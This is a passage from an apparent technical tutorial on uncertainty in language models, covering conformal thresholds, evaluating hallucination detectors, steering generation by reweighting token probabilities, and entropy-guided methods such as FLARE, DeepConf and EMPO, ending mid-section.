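Conformal methods use labeled calibration answers to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but different methods guarantee different things.

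Karimi and colleagues calibrate the threshold using only right answers. Suppose there are 199 of them and the user wants to accept at least 95% of future right answers. The threshold is then the 190th-lowest uncertainty score. A new right answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of scoring at or below the threshold and being accepted.

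This guarantee limits how often right answers are rejected, but not how often wrong ones are accepted. A random score would satisfy it by accepting about 95% of answers, whether right or wrong. According to the paper's abstract, the method also bounds the error rate among accepted answers, but the theorem doesn't establish this. In the experiments, though, that error rate was 4.4% for a chosen limit of 5% and 8.8% for a limit of 10%.

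Conformal risk control bounds a different quantity, the chance that the system gives an answer and the answer is wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses it for models that reason before answering. If *k* is the number of wrong answers that a threshold accepts among *n* calibration questions, the user picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration questions and a limit α of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers on those questions. The limit applies to the share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so if it answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so the error rate can exceed 5% for some topics or for a particular threshold.

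Both versions assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A random sample of last month's questions satisfies this assumption if next month's questions come from the same source. A new group of users or an update to the model can violate it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on separate labeled data but claims no conformal guarantee, partly because exchangeability can fail.

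The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that methods that use entailment to judge correctness may accept incomplete or misleading answers. The bound then applies to that looser definition of correctness.

### How many answers to label

How precisely a test measures a detector's AUROC depends mostly on how many right or wrong answers it includes, whichever number is smaller. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for a measured AUROC of 0.75, calculated with a standard formula.

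| Labeled answers | If 10% are wrong | If 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62–0.88 | 0.68–0.82 |
| 400 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.70–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.69–0.81 | 0.72–0.78 |

A detector that scores an AUROC of 0.75 on 200 test answers, 20 of them wrong, could be close to useless or very good. A detection rate at a fixed threshold is no more precise. If a detector catches 40 of 100 errors, the confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 30% to 50%.

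Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimated such intervals with a bootstrap, which means redrawing the test cases at random, with repeats, and recalculating the AUROC each time. On 1,634 answers, half of them wrong, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.751 with an interval of 0.727 to 0.773. The next two detectors, at 0.74 and 0.73, were statistically indistinguishable from it. Differences of 0.05 between methods therefore mean little when a comparison uses 200 answers per benchmark, as Pawar and colleagues' does. Comparing two detectors on the same redrawn answers usually estimates the difference more precisely.

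A bootstrap interval can be misleadingly narrow when errors are very rare. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a method based on agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.932 on commonsense questions, with a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976. Only five of the 200 answers were wrong. The bootstrap reused those five errors, so it couldn't show how the detector would handle other kinds of error. The formula behind the table gives a much wider interval, with a lower end of about 0.78.

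### Retesting for new languages, domains and models

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over four models, of a classifier that used the models' attention scores to detect wrong answers about capitals.

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
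|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | about 0.62 | about 0.54 | about 0.56 | about 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The models contained usable information about errors in every language, but a classifier trained only on English was close to guessing in three of the four others. Labeled examples from each language mostly fixed this. Even if AUROC is stable across languages, the same threshold may not work. The models' accuracy on these questions was about 65% lower in Bengali and Urdu than in English, so a flagged answer would have a different chance of being wrong.

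A threshold tuned on one subject can fail on another for the same reason. Cherif tested small models that were wrong on 93% of questions about misconceptions and 2.5% of commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned on the misconception questions had an average F1 of 0.85 there and 0.06 on the commonsense questions. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.96 and 0.05, so even the 0.85 is no evidence of useful detection. Three of the six methods, including semantic entropy, also gave right answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a sign of this problem.

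Trained detectors also often fail on new datasets. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.80 on that dataset but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. When they trained DRIFT separately for each of 12 models, its AUROC on HaluBench ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The method therefore worked on many models, but this doesn't show that a detector trained on one model would work on another, and HALT failed when used that way.

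After a model update, the user can reuse the test questions, but the new answers need new labels. Between tests, the user can easily watch for changes by tracking the share of flagged answers. If it rises from 8% to 15%, for example, the model or its users have probably changed, and the old threshold may no longer be valid.

### A short checklist

1. Sample real questions, let the current model answer them, and set some aside for the final test.
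2. Have people label a few hundred answers. Use a language-model judge for the rest only if it agrees with them.
3. Check whether labeling errors are more common for long answers.
4. Compare the detector with answer length, answer probability and a text-only classifier.
5. Choose a false-alarm budget, and report the share of errors caught and the error rate among accepted answers.
6. Give confidence intervals and the number of wrong answers behind them.
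7. If using a conformal threshold, write down exactly which rate it bounds.
8. Repeat the test for each language and subject, and after every change of model, prompt or sampling settings.

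## Steering text by reweighting next-token probabilities

Controlled generation aims to produce text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone or simple vocabulary, while keeping the model's fluency. It relies on a detector that can estimate from an unfinished text how likely the finished text is to have that property. A program then uses the estimate to choose the next token.

### From detection to control

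Let *x*<sub><t</sub> be the text so far, *x*<sub>t</sub> the next token and *a* the event that the finished text has the property. There are two ways to calculate the probability that *x*<sub>t</sub> comes next and the finished text has the property. One starts with the token and the other with the property:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t) = P(a \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$$

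Dividing both sides by the chance of the property before the token gives Bayes' rule, in the form that *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times \frac{P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The left side is the next-token distribution for text with the property. It equals the ordinary distribution multiplied by the ratio by which each token raises or lowers the chance of the property. Running a detector before and after the token measures this ratio, so detection and control use the same quantity. Conversely, one can build a detector by comparing the ordinary model with a model of text that has the property.

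Suppose a model is writing a restaurant review that begins "The soup was", and the goal is a positive review. The denominator is the same for every token, so only the relative sizes of the chances matter:

| Next word | Ordinary probability | Chance of a positive review | Relative to "fine" | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
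| delicious | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The products sum to 1.15, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. "Cold" is still possible because some positive reviews begin with a complaint.

Many methods raise the ratio to a power, the strength. A strength of 0 leaves the model alone and a strength of 1 follows Bayes' rule. Larger values exaggerate the evidence:

| Strength | cold | fine | delicious |
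|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

High strength makes the text less varied and can promote very odd words. Suppose a fourth word, "ambrosial", has a probability of only 0.001 but guarantees a positive review, which gives it a ratio of 5. Its new probability is about 4% at strength 4 and 23% at strength 8. Many methods therefore consider only tokens that were fairly likely before reweighting.

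The exact probability that the finished text will have the property can almost never be computed, because it depends on every possible way to finish the text. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### A classifier for unfinished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a separate classifier to predict from an incomplete text whether the finished text will have the desired property, whereas an ordinary classifier judges only the text so far. To make the training data, it cuts each labeled text off after every token and gives each piece the label of the whole text. At each step of generation, it adds each of the 200 most likely next tokens to the text in turn, runs the classifier on the result, and multiplies the classifier's probability by the language model's probability for that token.

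They tested this on poetry, which requires planning ahead. GPT-2 was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a rhyming second line in iambic pentameter. In one case, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the steered model wrote "pretty", which left the tenth syllable free for "clear". The method combined three classifiers, for meter, rhyme and the end of the sentence, by adding their log-probabilities, which assumes that the three properties are independent given the text so far.

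### A pair of models

Running a classifier on every candidate token is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a small language model that they train on labeled text, with the label at the start. The label lets the model give probabilities for text with the property, *P*<sup>+</sup>, and text without it, *P*<sup>−</sup>. If both kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

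$$P(a \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P^+(x_{1:t})}{P^+(x_{1:t}) + P^-(x_{1:t})}$$

Two runs of the small model cover the whole vocabulary, because each run returns a probability for every possible next token. Steered generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unsteered model and 3.1 for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal activations.

The contrast also removes much of what the two kinds of text have in common. A model trained on positive film reviews tends to turn any prompt into a film review. But the word "cinematic" is likely in both positive and negative reviews, so it largely cancels out, leaving mostly the difference in tone. With this method, a model trained on film reviews could control the tone of passages from books.

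DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, uses two separately trained models. The expert learns from text with the desired property and the anti-expert from text without it. With *z* for logits and α for strength, the new distribution is

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\right)$$

This multiplies each token's probability by (*P*<sup>+</sup>/*P*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>α</sup>. If both models were perfect, *P*<sup>+</sup>/*P*<sup>−</sup> would be the factor by which the token changes the odds of the property, whereas Bayes' rule uses the factor by which it changes the property's probability. In the soup example, the odds ratios are 0.37, 0.84 and 5.0, so at strength 1 the probability of "delicious" rises to 0.70, compared with 0.52 under Bayes' rule. The same strength can therefore have different effects in different methods.

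### One model with and without its context

The comparison can also use a single model that reads two different inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to rely on a supplied document when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. Their method, context-aware decoding, compares the next-token distributions with and without the document *c*:

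$$\tilde{P}(x_t) \propto P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how strongly the token suggests that the document was in the input. Here is an invented case with α = 1:

| Answer | Without the document | With the document | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
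| Four | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"Two" is the likelier answer even with the document, but the document made "Three" four times as likely, and steering amplifies that change.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on questions whose documents had a random name in place of the correct answer. LLaMA 30B gave the answer in the altered document 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. On news summaries, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The answers counted as correct in the altered documents were all false. Context-aware decoding makes a model follow its source more closely, so it improves accuracy only if the source is accurate. It can also lower accuracy when the source doesn't conflict with what the model learned in training. On the original questions, the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model fell from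 85.5% to 82.5%, though that model had already been trained on them. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent the method from making output worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) also addresses faithfulness to a source.

Classifier-free guidance, which came from image generation, uses the same formula with the prompt in place of the document. Its strength γ equals 1 + α. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) found that a γ of 1.5 raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 56.0% to 52.7%. The user can also replace the empty comparison input with a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. Each token needs two runs of the full model, which almost doubles the computation.

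### The cost in fluency

Researchers usually measure fluency by the perplexity of the steered text under another language model, where lower is better. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to make GPT-2 less toxic. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored the continuations with a commercial toxicity classifier.

| Method | Chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | Perplexity |
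|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.52 | 25 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.36 | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.19 | 52 |
| DExperts, both models | 0.13 | 32 |

Every method made the text less predictable, but by very different amounts. DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi with a much smaller loss of predictability, and human raters found its text as fluent as GPT-2's. The toxicity figures are less certain, because the classifiers used to measure toxicity overestimate it in text that mentions minorities. Some of the apparent improvement could come from avoiding those mentions.

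Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of quality, because a difficult constraint or an unusual style raises it without necessarily making the text worse. In the couplet experiment, FUDGE raised the share of correct completions from 0% to 44% and perplexity from 44 to 71, but Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 334. His lines met the automatic test for meter, rhyme and sentence ending only 45% of the time, so that test was too narrow.

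Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested 12 systems on the same prompts, using several classifiers and a fluency score that corrects for how common each word is. Text from a prompted Falcon 40B model was far less fluent than GeDi's by perplexity (about 1,900 compared with 99), but more fluent by the corrected score.

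Most systems did worse in this comparison than in their original papers. GeDi still produced the intended sentiment 91% of the time, about the same as prompting the much larger LLaMA 2 70B Chat. When controlling topic, GeDi succeeded 84% of the time and the prompted model 56%. DExperts scored 50% on sentiment, which is chance, although it scored about 95% on neutral prompts in its original tests. A gap this large suggests a problem with how the system was run. For example, DExperts switches between positive and negative text by reversing the sign of α, so leaving the sign fixed would give about 50%.

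More recently, *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) applied FUDGE to a much larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, to steer it toward Japanese that beginners could follow. The table shows results from simulated conversations, where λ is the weight on the difficulty classifier.

| Method | Words above the learner's level | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 15.7% | 4.62 |
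| Detailed prompt | 14.4% | 4.50 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.25 | 14.2% | 4.87 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.5 | 14.3% | 5.16 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.8 | 13.3% | 5.13 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.9 | 11.9% | 5.23 |

This version departs from Bayes' rule by averaging the logits, with weight λ on the classifier and 1 − λ on the model. At λ = 0.8, it multiplies the model's logits by 0.2, which flattens the model's distribution as much as a temperature of 5 would. Perplexity still rose only slightly up to λ = 0.9, but fluency fell sharply above that. The text probably stayed fluent up to that point because the program chose only among the model's 50 most likely tokens, as Jin and colleagues also suspect.

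Six students of Japanese then talked with each version. They understood 39% of replies with the simple prompt and 83% with FUDGE at λ = 0.8, and they rated the FUDGE replies as more natural. With the prompts, the language became harder as the conversation went on, while with FUDGE the difficulty stayed steady. The study is small, but the large difference suggests that modest changes in automatic scores can matter a lot to readers.

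Weak steering can improve fluency. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested classifier-free guidance on masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. On a sentiment task, a guidance strength of 0.5 lowered perplexity from 84 to 31. Above a strength of about 1, perplexity rose again, and at 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its lowest value, depending on the task. The extra strength added little control. The success rate for including five required keywords rose from 32% without guidance to 65% at 0.5, but was 60% at 4.

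Using a single strength for the whole text may be part of the problem. *ECO Decoding* (2025) sets the strength at each step based on entropy. To control several properties at once, *C³TG* (2025) combines their distributions with a weighted geometric mean, which gives each property its own strength.

### Why steering one token at a time goes wrong

If the estimated chance of the property were exact, choosing each token by Bayes' rule would give the right distribution over whole texts. In practice, the estimates are approximate, and many programs only check whether the text so far has broken a rule. They set the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescale the rest, which is called token masking or locally constrained decoding.

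*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the prompt "The Fed says" and a ban on words of more than five letters. Token masking allows "infl" because it has only four letters. The model was probably going to write "inflation", which is too long, so it has to continue with something unnatural.

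Suppose the first token is "infl" with a probability of 0.8 or "it" with 0.2. Only 1% of the model's continuations of "infl" obey the rule, compared with 50% for "it". Neither token breaks the rule yet, so masking still chooses "infl" 80% of the time. Among complete texts that obey the rule, the proportions are very different:

$$P(\text{it} \mid \text{rule}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.100}{0.108} = 0.93$$

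Masking therefore guarantees that the output so far obeys the rule, but it can greatly overproduce texts that the model would rarely have written under that rule. Raising the strength above 1 causes a similar distortion even with exact estimates, because the program rescales the probabilities separately at every step.

An exact alternative is to generate complete texts without steering and discard those that break the rule. In this example, about one text in nine would be kept. The method would be impractical for a rule that only one text in a million satisfies.

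Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable complete one, can instead favor very short texts. With a large search, the most probable completion of "The Fed says" under LLaMA was just "no". Long completions were more likely in total, but their probability was spread over a huge number of strings.

### Keeping several partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion by writing several texts in parallel and moving computation toward the promising ones. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the target over complete texts as

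$$g(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, \Phi(x)$$

Here *p* is the model's probability and Φ is a score for how well the text meets the requirements. For a strict rule, Φ is 1 or 0. *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The program starts with, for example, ten empty texts of weight 1 and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend:** add a token to each text, using masking for any rule that is cheap to check.
2. **Reweight:** multiply each text's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If there is also a slower check, multiply by the new score divided by the old one.
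3. **Resample:** draw ten texts in proportion to their weights and give them equal weights again. This copies promising texts and drops weak ones.

In the "Fed" example, about eight of the ten texts begin with "infl" and two with "it". This calculation assumes for simplicity that the next token decides whether each text can obey the rule. Only 1% of the probability after "infl" goes to allowed tokens, so those texts each get a weight of 0.01, while the texts beginning with "it" each get 0.5. The total weights are 0.08 and 1.00, so texts beginning with "it" make up 93% of the resampled texts on average, which is the correct share.

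Resampling at every step would needlessly reduce variety, so the program first measures how evenly the weights are spread. It computes the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This is 10 if all ten weights are equal and 2.3 in this example. Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of texts. That threshold is 3.3 here, so the program would resample.

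Tests of the method used ten partial texts on four tasks. One of the slower checks ran unfinished Python programs to look for errors, and another tested whether the columns in a database query exist in the right tables. The table shows accuracy for every task except the molecule task, for which it shows a score for how closely the molecules resemble drugs.

| Task | Model alone | Token masking | Full method |
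|---|---|---|---|
| Writing goals for a planning program | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Python for data science | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from resampling. Correcting the weights without extra checks raised the score on database queries from 0.56 to 0.60 but made no difference on planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion from masking may be worse in ordinary prose than in code.

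The weights also measured confidence. The researchers grouped outputs with the same meaning and added up the weights in each group. These totals correlated with quality at about 0.8 on three tasks and 0.37 on Python. Each total is the steered model's probability of expressing that meaning, so the same run can both control the text and estimate how uncertain the result is.

Sequential Monte Carlo still needs enough partial texts. If all ten reach dead ends, reweighting can't help, and the number needed grows quickly as the steered distribution moves away from the one used to propose tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) improves the proposals by looking ahead. It represents the rule as a machine with a finite number of states and can combine this with a small statistical approximation of the language model. The method guarantees that the text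 satisfies the rule within a fixed length and needs far fewer partial texts.

Other recent work changes the method's target. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds a reward for good text to the target, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines several models. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the technique to control grammar in text from small models. In each case, better sampling can't correct a flawed score. If a toxicity classifier wrongly penalizes mentions of a minority, a more accurate sampler will avoid those mentions more reliably.

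### What access each method needs

Every method here has to change the next-token distribution at each step and then continue from the chosen token. None requires changing the main model's weights, but most require access to many of its probabilities.

| Method | Access to the main model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step | A classifier trained on unfinished texts |
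| GeDi and DExperts | The same | One or two small models that use the same tokens |
| Context-aware decoding and classifier-free guidance | Logits for two inputs | No training, but about twice the computation |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Usually the full distribution for several partial texts | A score that works on unfinished texts |

Commercial interfaces once returned enough log-probabilities for limited steering. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 using only the top 100 log-probabilities for each token, which reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 0.52 to 0.11. Current interfaces return far fewer or none, so these methods now mostly require open weights.

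With text-only access, a user can still generate several complete replies and keep the best one, but this works only if at least one of them is good enough. Jin and colleagues sampled five replies and chose the one with the simplest vocabulary. The students understood 58% of the chosen replies, more than with the simple prompt but well below the 83% with FUDGE.

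## Letting uncertainty and surprise guide generation

Steering text toward a chosen property requires a separate estimate of that property, such as a classifier for tone, but a program can act on the model's surprisal or entropy without one. It can choose a word because the word's surprisal is high, or respond to high entropy by searching for information, sampling more answers or declining to answer. Developers can also train a model to reduce its semantic entropy, though entropy may then no longer be a useful warning of errors.

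### Puns that are surprising only up close

He, Peng and Liang (2019), in *Pun Generation with Surprise*, use the example of someone who swallows food coloring and feels they have "dyed a little inside". The nearby words make readers expect "died", but the food coloring makes "dyed" fit too. With *w*<sup>p</sup> for the pun word, *w*<sup>a</sup> for the word it replaces and *c* for the context, they measure surprise as

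$$S(c) = -\log \frac{p(w^p \mid c)}{p(w^a \mid c)}$$

They compute this once with two words on either side as the context (local surprise) and once with the whole text (global surprise). The pun score is local surprise divided by global surprise, or −1 if either is negative. If "died" is 100 times as likely as "dyed" given the nearby words, but only 5 times as likely given the whole text, the local surprise is 4.61 and the global surprise is 1.61, so the score is 2.86. A random word would be about equally surprising in both contexts, so it would score about 1.

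The score needs two words with different spellings. In the banker joke, both meanings of "interest" share one spelling, so there is no second word to compare.

The score is better at detecting puns than at ranking them by funniness. Its rank correlation with people's funniness ratings was 0.46 on a mixture of puns and ordinary sentences. Among puns alone, it was 0.26 in one dataset and 0.08 in another, and neither of these was statistically significant.

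The researchers therefore generated puns with a recipe based on the same idea instead of maximizing the score. For "hare" and "hair", their program finds an ordinary sentence with "hair" near the end and replaces it with "hare", which creates local surprise. It then replaces an early noun with a word related to "hare", which lowers global surprise. One result was "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut". The table shows people's ratings for 150 pairs of words.

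| Method | Rated a pun | Funniness (1–5) | Grammar (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence containing the pun word | 4.6% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Earlier neural pun generator | 9.2% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Swapping the words | 27.0% | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Swapping and adding a related word | 31.4% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Puns by human experts | 78.9% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Most of the success came from the swap. Adding the related word raised it by only about four percentage points and made the grammar worse, so these ratings only modestly support the idea that the wider context matters.

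### Adjusting the sampling

A program can change its sampling settings at each step according to the token entropy. Suppose it normally samples at temperature 1 but switches to 0.5 when the entropy is above 0.9. The toy model's entropy for the capital of France is 0.94, so the switch would cut the chance of "London" from 10% to 2%. In a short story, though, high entropy may only mean that many words would fit, and the same rule would make the writing less varied.

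Other methods, such as top-H, use entropy to decide which unlikely tokens to exclude. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) discusses such methods for models that learn from their own answers, because excluding unlikely tokens from those answers can make the models overconfident. The paper's own entropy-based sampler overcorrected and made the model underconfident, though it was tested in only one run.

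### Looking something up

Low token probabilities can also tell a program when to search for information. FLARE, from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token's probability is at least a threshold θ, the program keeps the draft.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the documents it finds.

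A draft might wrongly say that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania. Searching for that sentence could return misleading pages, so the program either removes the uncertain words from the query or replaces the query with a question about which university Biden attended.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a version of GPT-3.5 on up to 500 questions per dataset. The table shows accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts, and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions about common knowledge.

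| When the program searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2% | 72.9% |
| Once, before the answer | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| At every sentence, using the previous one as the query | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| FLARE | 51.0% | 77.3% |

Much of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA came from better queries. Searching for every sentence with the full draft as the query reached 48.8%, so removing uncertain words and searching only when needed added about two points. Selective searching mattered more on StrategyQA, where accuracy fell once the program searched for more than half of the sentences. FLARE did not significantly improve results on two other datasets, one of conversations and one of long explanations.

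The rule can trigger a search just because a phrase is unusual. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold because of its wording alone, 64% of sentences will trigger a search. A false claim that the model writes confidently won't trigger one. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticizes FLARE and a later method, DRAGIN, for reacting late, because the model has to produce uncertain text before the search can begin.

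### Sampling more and stopping early

When a model solves a problem by majority vote over many reasoning traces, entropy-like scores can show which traces to abandon and when to stop sampling. DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, scores each position by the average surprisal of the *k* most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

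A high value means high confidence, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very high surprisals. The toy model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 1.30, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 3.08. The method averages this score over a moving window of 2,048 tokens, so that a confident passage can't hide a weak one elsewhere. It then takes these steps:

1. Generate 16 complete traces and record the lowest window score in each.
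2. Set a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces would pass. A cautious version uses the top 90%.
3. Generate more traces, abandoning each one as soon as its window score falls below the threshold.
4. Let each remaining trace vote for its answer, weighted by its confidence. Stop when one answer has 95% of the weight or after 512 traces.

The table compares the strict version with an ordinary majority vote over 512 traces on mathematics competitions.

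| Model and competition | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

The savings are clearer than the changes in accuracy. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and averaging over 64 runs doesn't add problems.

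Filtering by confidence fails when wrong traces are the most confident. In a separate test on finished traces, Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% with the most confident endings. This lowered GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%, while keeping the top 90% left it unchanged. Sampling until the answers agree has a similar weakness, because it stops early when the model repeats the same mistake.

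Entropy can also improve the vote without stopping generation early. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) divided 128 samples per question into 16 groups of eight. A group with low entropy keeps most of its voting weight for its own answer, while a group with high entropy passes more of its weight to groups with similar reasoning. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, this raised a small model's accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Picking the right answer whenever any group had it would have reached 44.7%.

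*ConCISE* (2025) stops a single reasoning trace once a confidence detector's score passes 0.5. The detector uses a short prompt and a set of words that indicate confidence, much like the label words in simple detectors. The detector's accuracy largely determines whether stopping is safe. This is a concern because Welch and colleagues found that a model's confidence after reasoning can mostly reflect that the trace has already stated the answer.

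### Withholding uncertain answers

A system can also decline to answer when semantic entropy is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions, 140 of them correctly, and a program computes discrete semantic entropy from ten samples per question.

| Highest entropy allowed | Answers given | Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy |
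|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 100% | 140 | 70% |
| 1.2 | 170 | 85% | 135 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 140 | 70% | 120 | 86% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 90 | 90% |

A limit of 0.6 accepts an answer only if at least eight of the ten samples agree and any others all give the same alternative. It withholds 40 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Raising the limit to 1.2 would let through 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. Even the strictest limit lets through ten wrong answers, because the model repeats those mistakes in all ten samples.

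The system can pass a question to a stronger model instead of withholding an uncertain answer. Mudgal (2026) tested this in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, sampling five answers per question. In one case, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.34, so the program passed the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which correctly answered B. On HellaSwag, passing uncertain questions to the larger model raised accuracy from 24% to 62%.

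Token entropy could not have guided this choice because it averaged below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 combinations of models and datasets, whether the answers were right or wrong. Semantic entropy also failed with Gemma 3 1B, which repeated its wrong answers so consistently that their entropy was too low for the program to pass them on.

These tests used only 20 to 50 questions per combination. None of the seven methods sent every question to the larger model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right questions and how much from using a better model often.

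### Rewarding low semantic entropy

If consistent answers are more often right, training a model to be consistent might make it more accurate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, do this with a method called EMPO, which needs questions but no answers. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the program clusters their final answers by meaning. The reward for a response is the share of the group in its cluster:

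$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of responses in the cluster of response } i}{\text{number of responses}}$$

If ten responses split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, their rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Training subtracts the group's average reward, 0.46, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.18. This gives 0.78, −0.89 and −2.00, so training makes the most common answer more likely and the other two less likely, even if the most common answer is wrong.

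The table compares EMPO with training that rewards only correct answers. The mathematics figures are averages over five tests.

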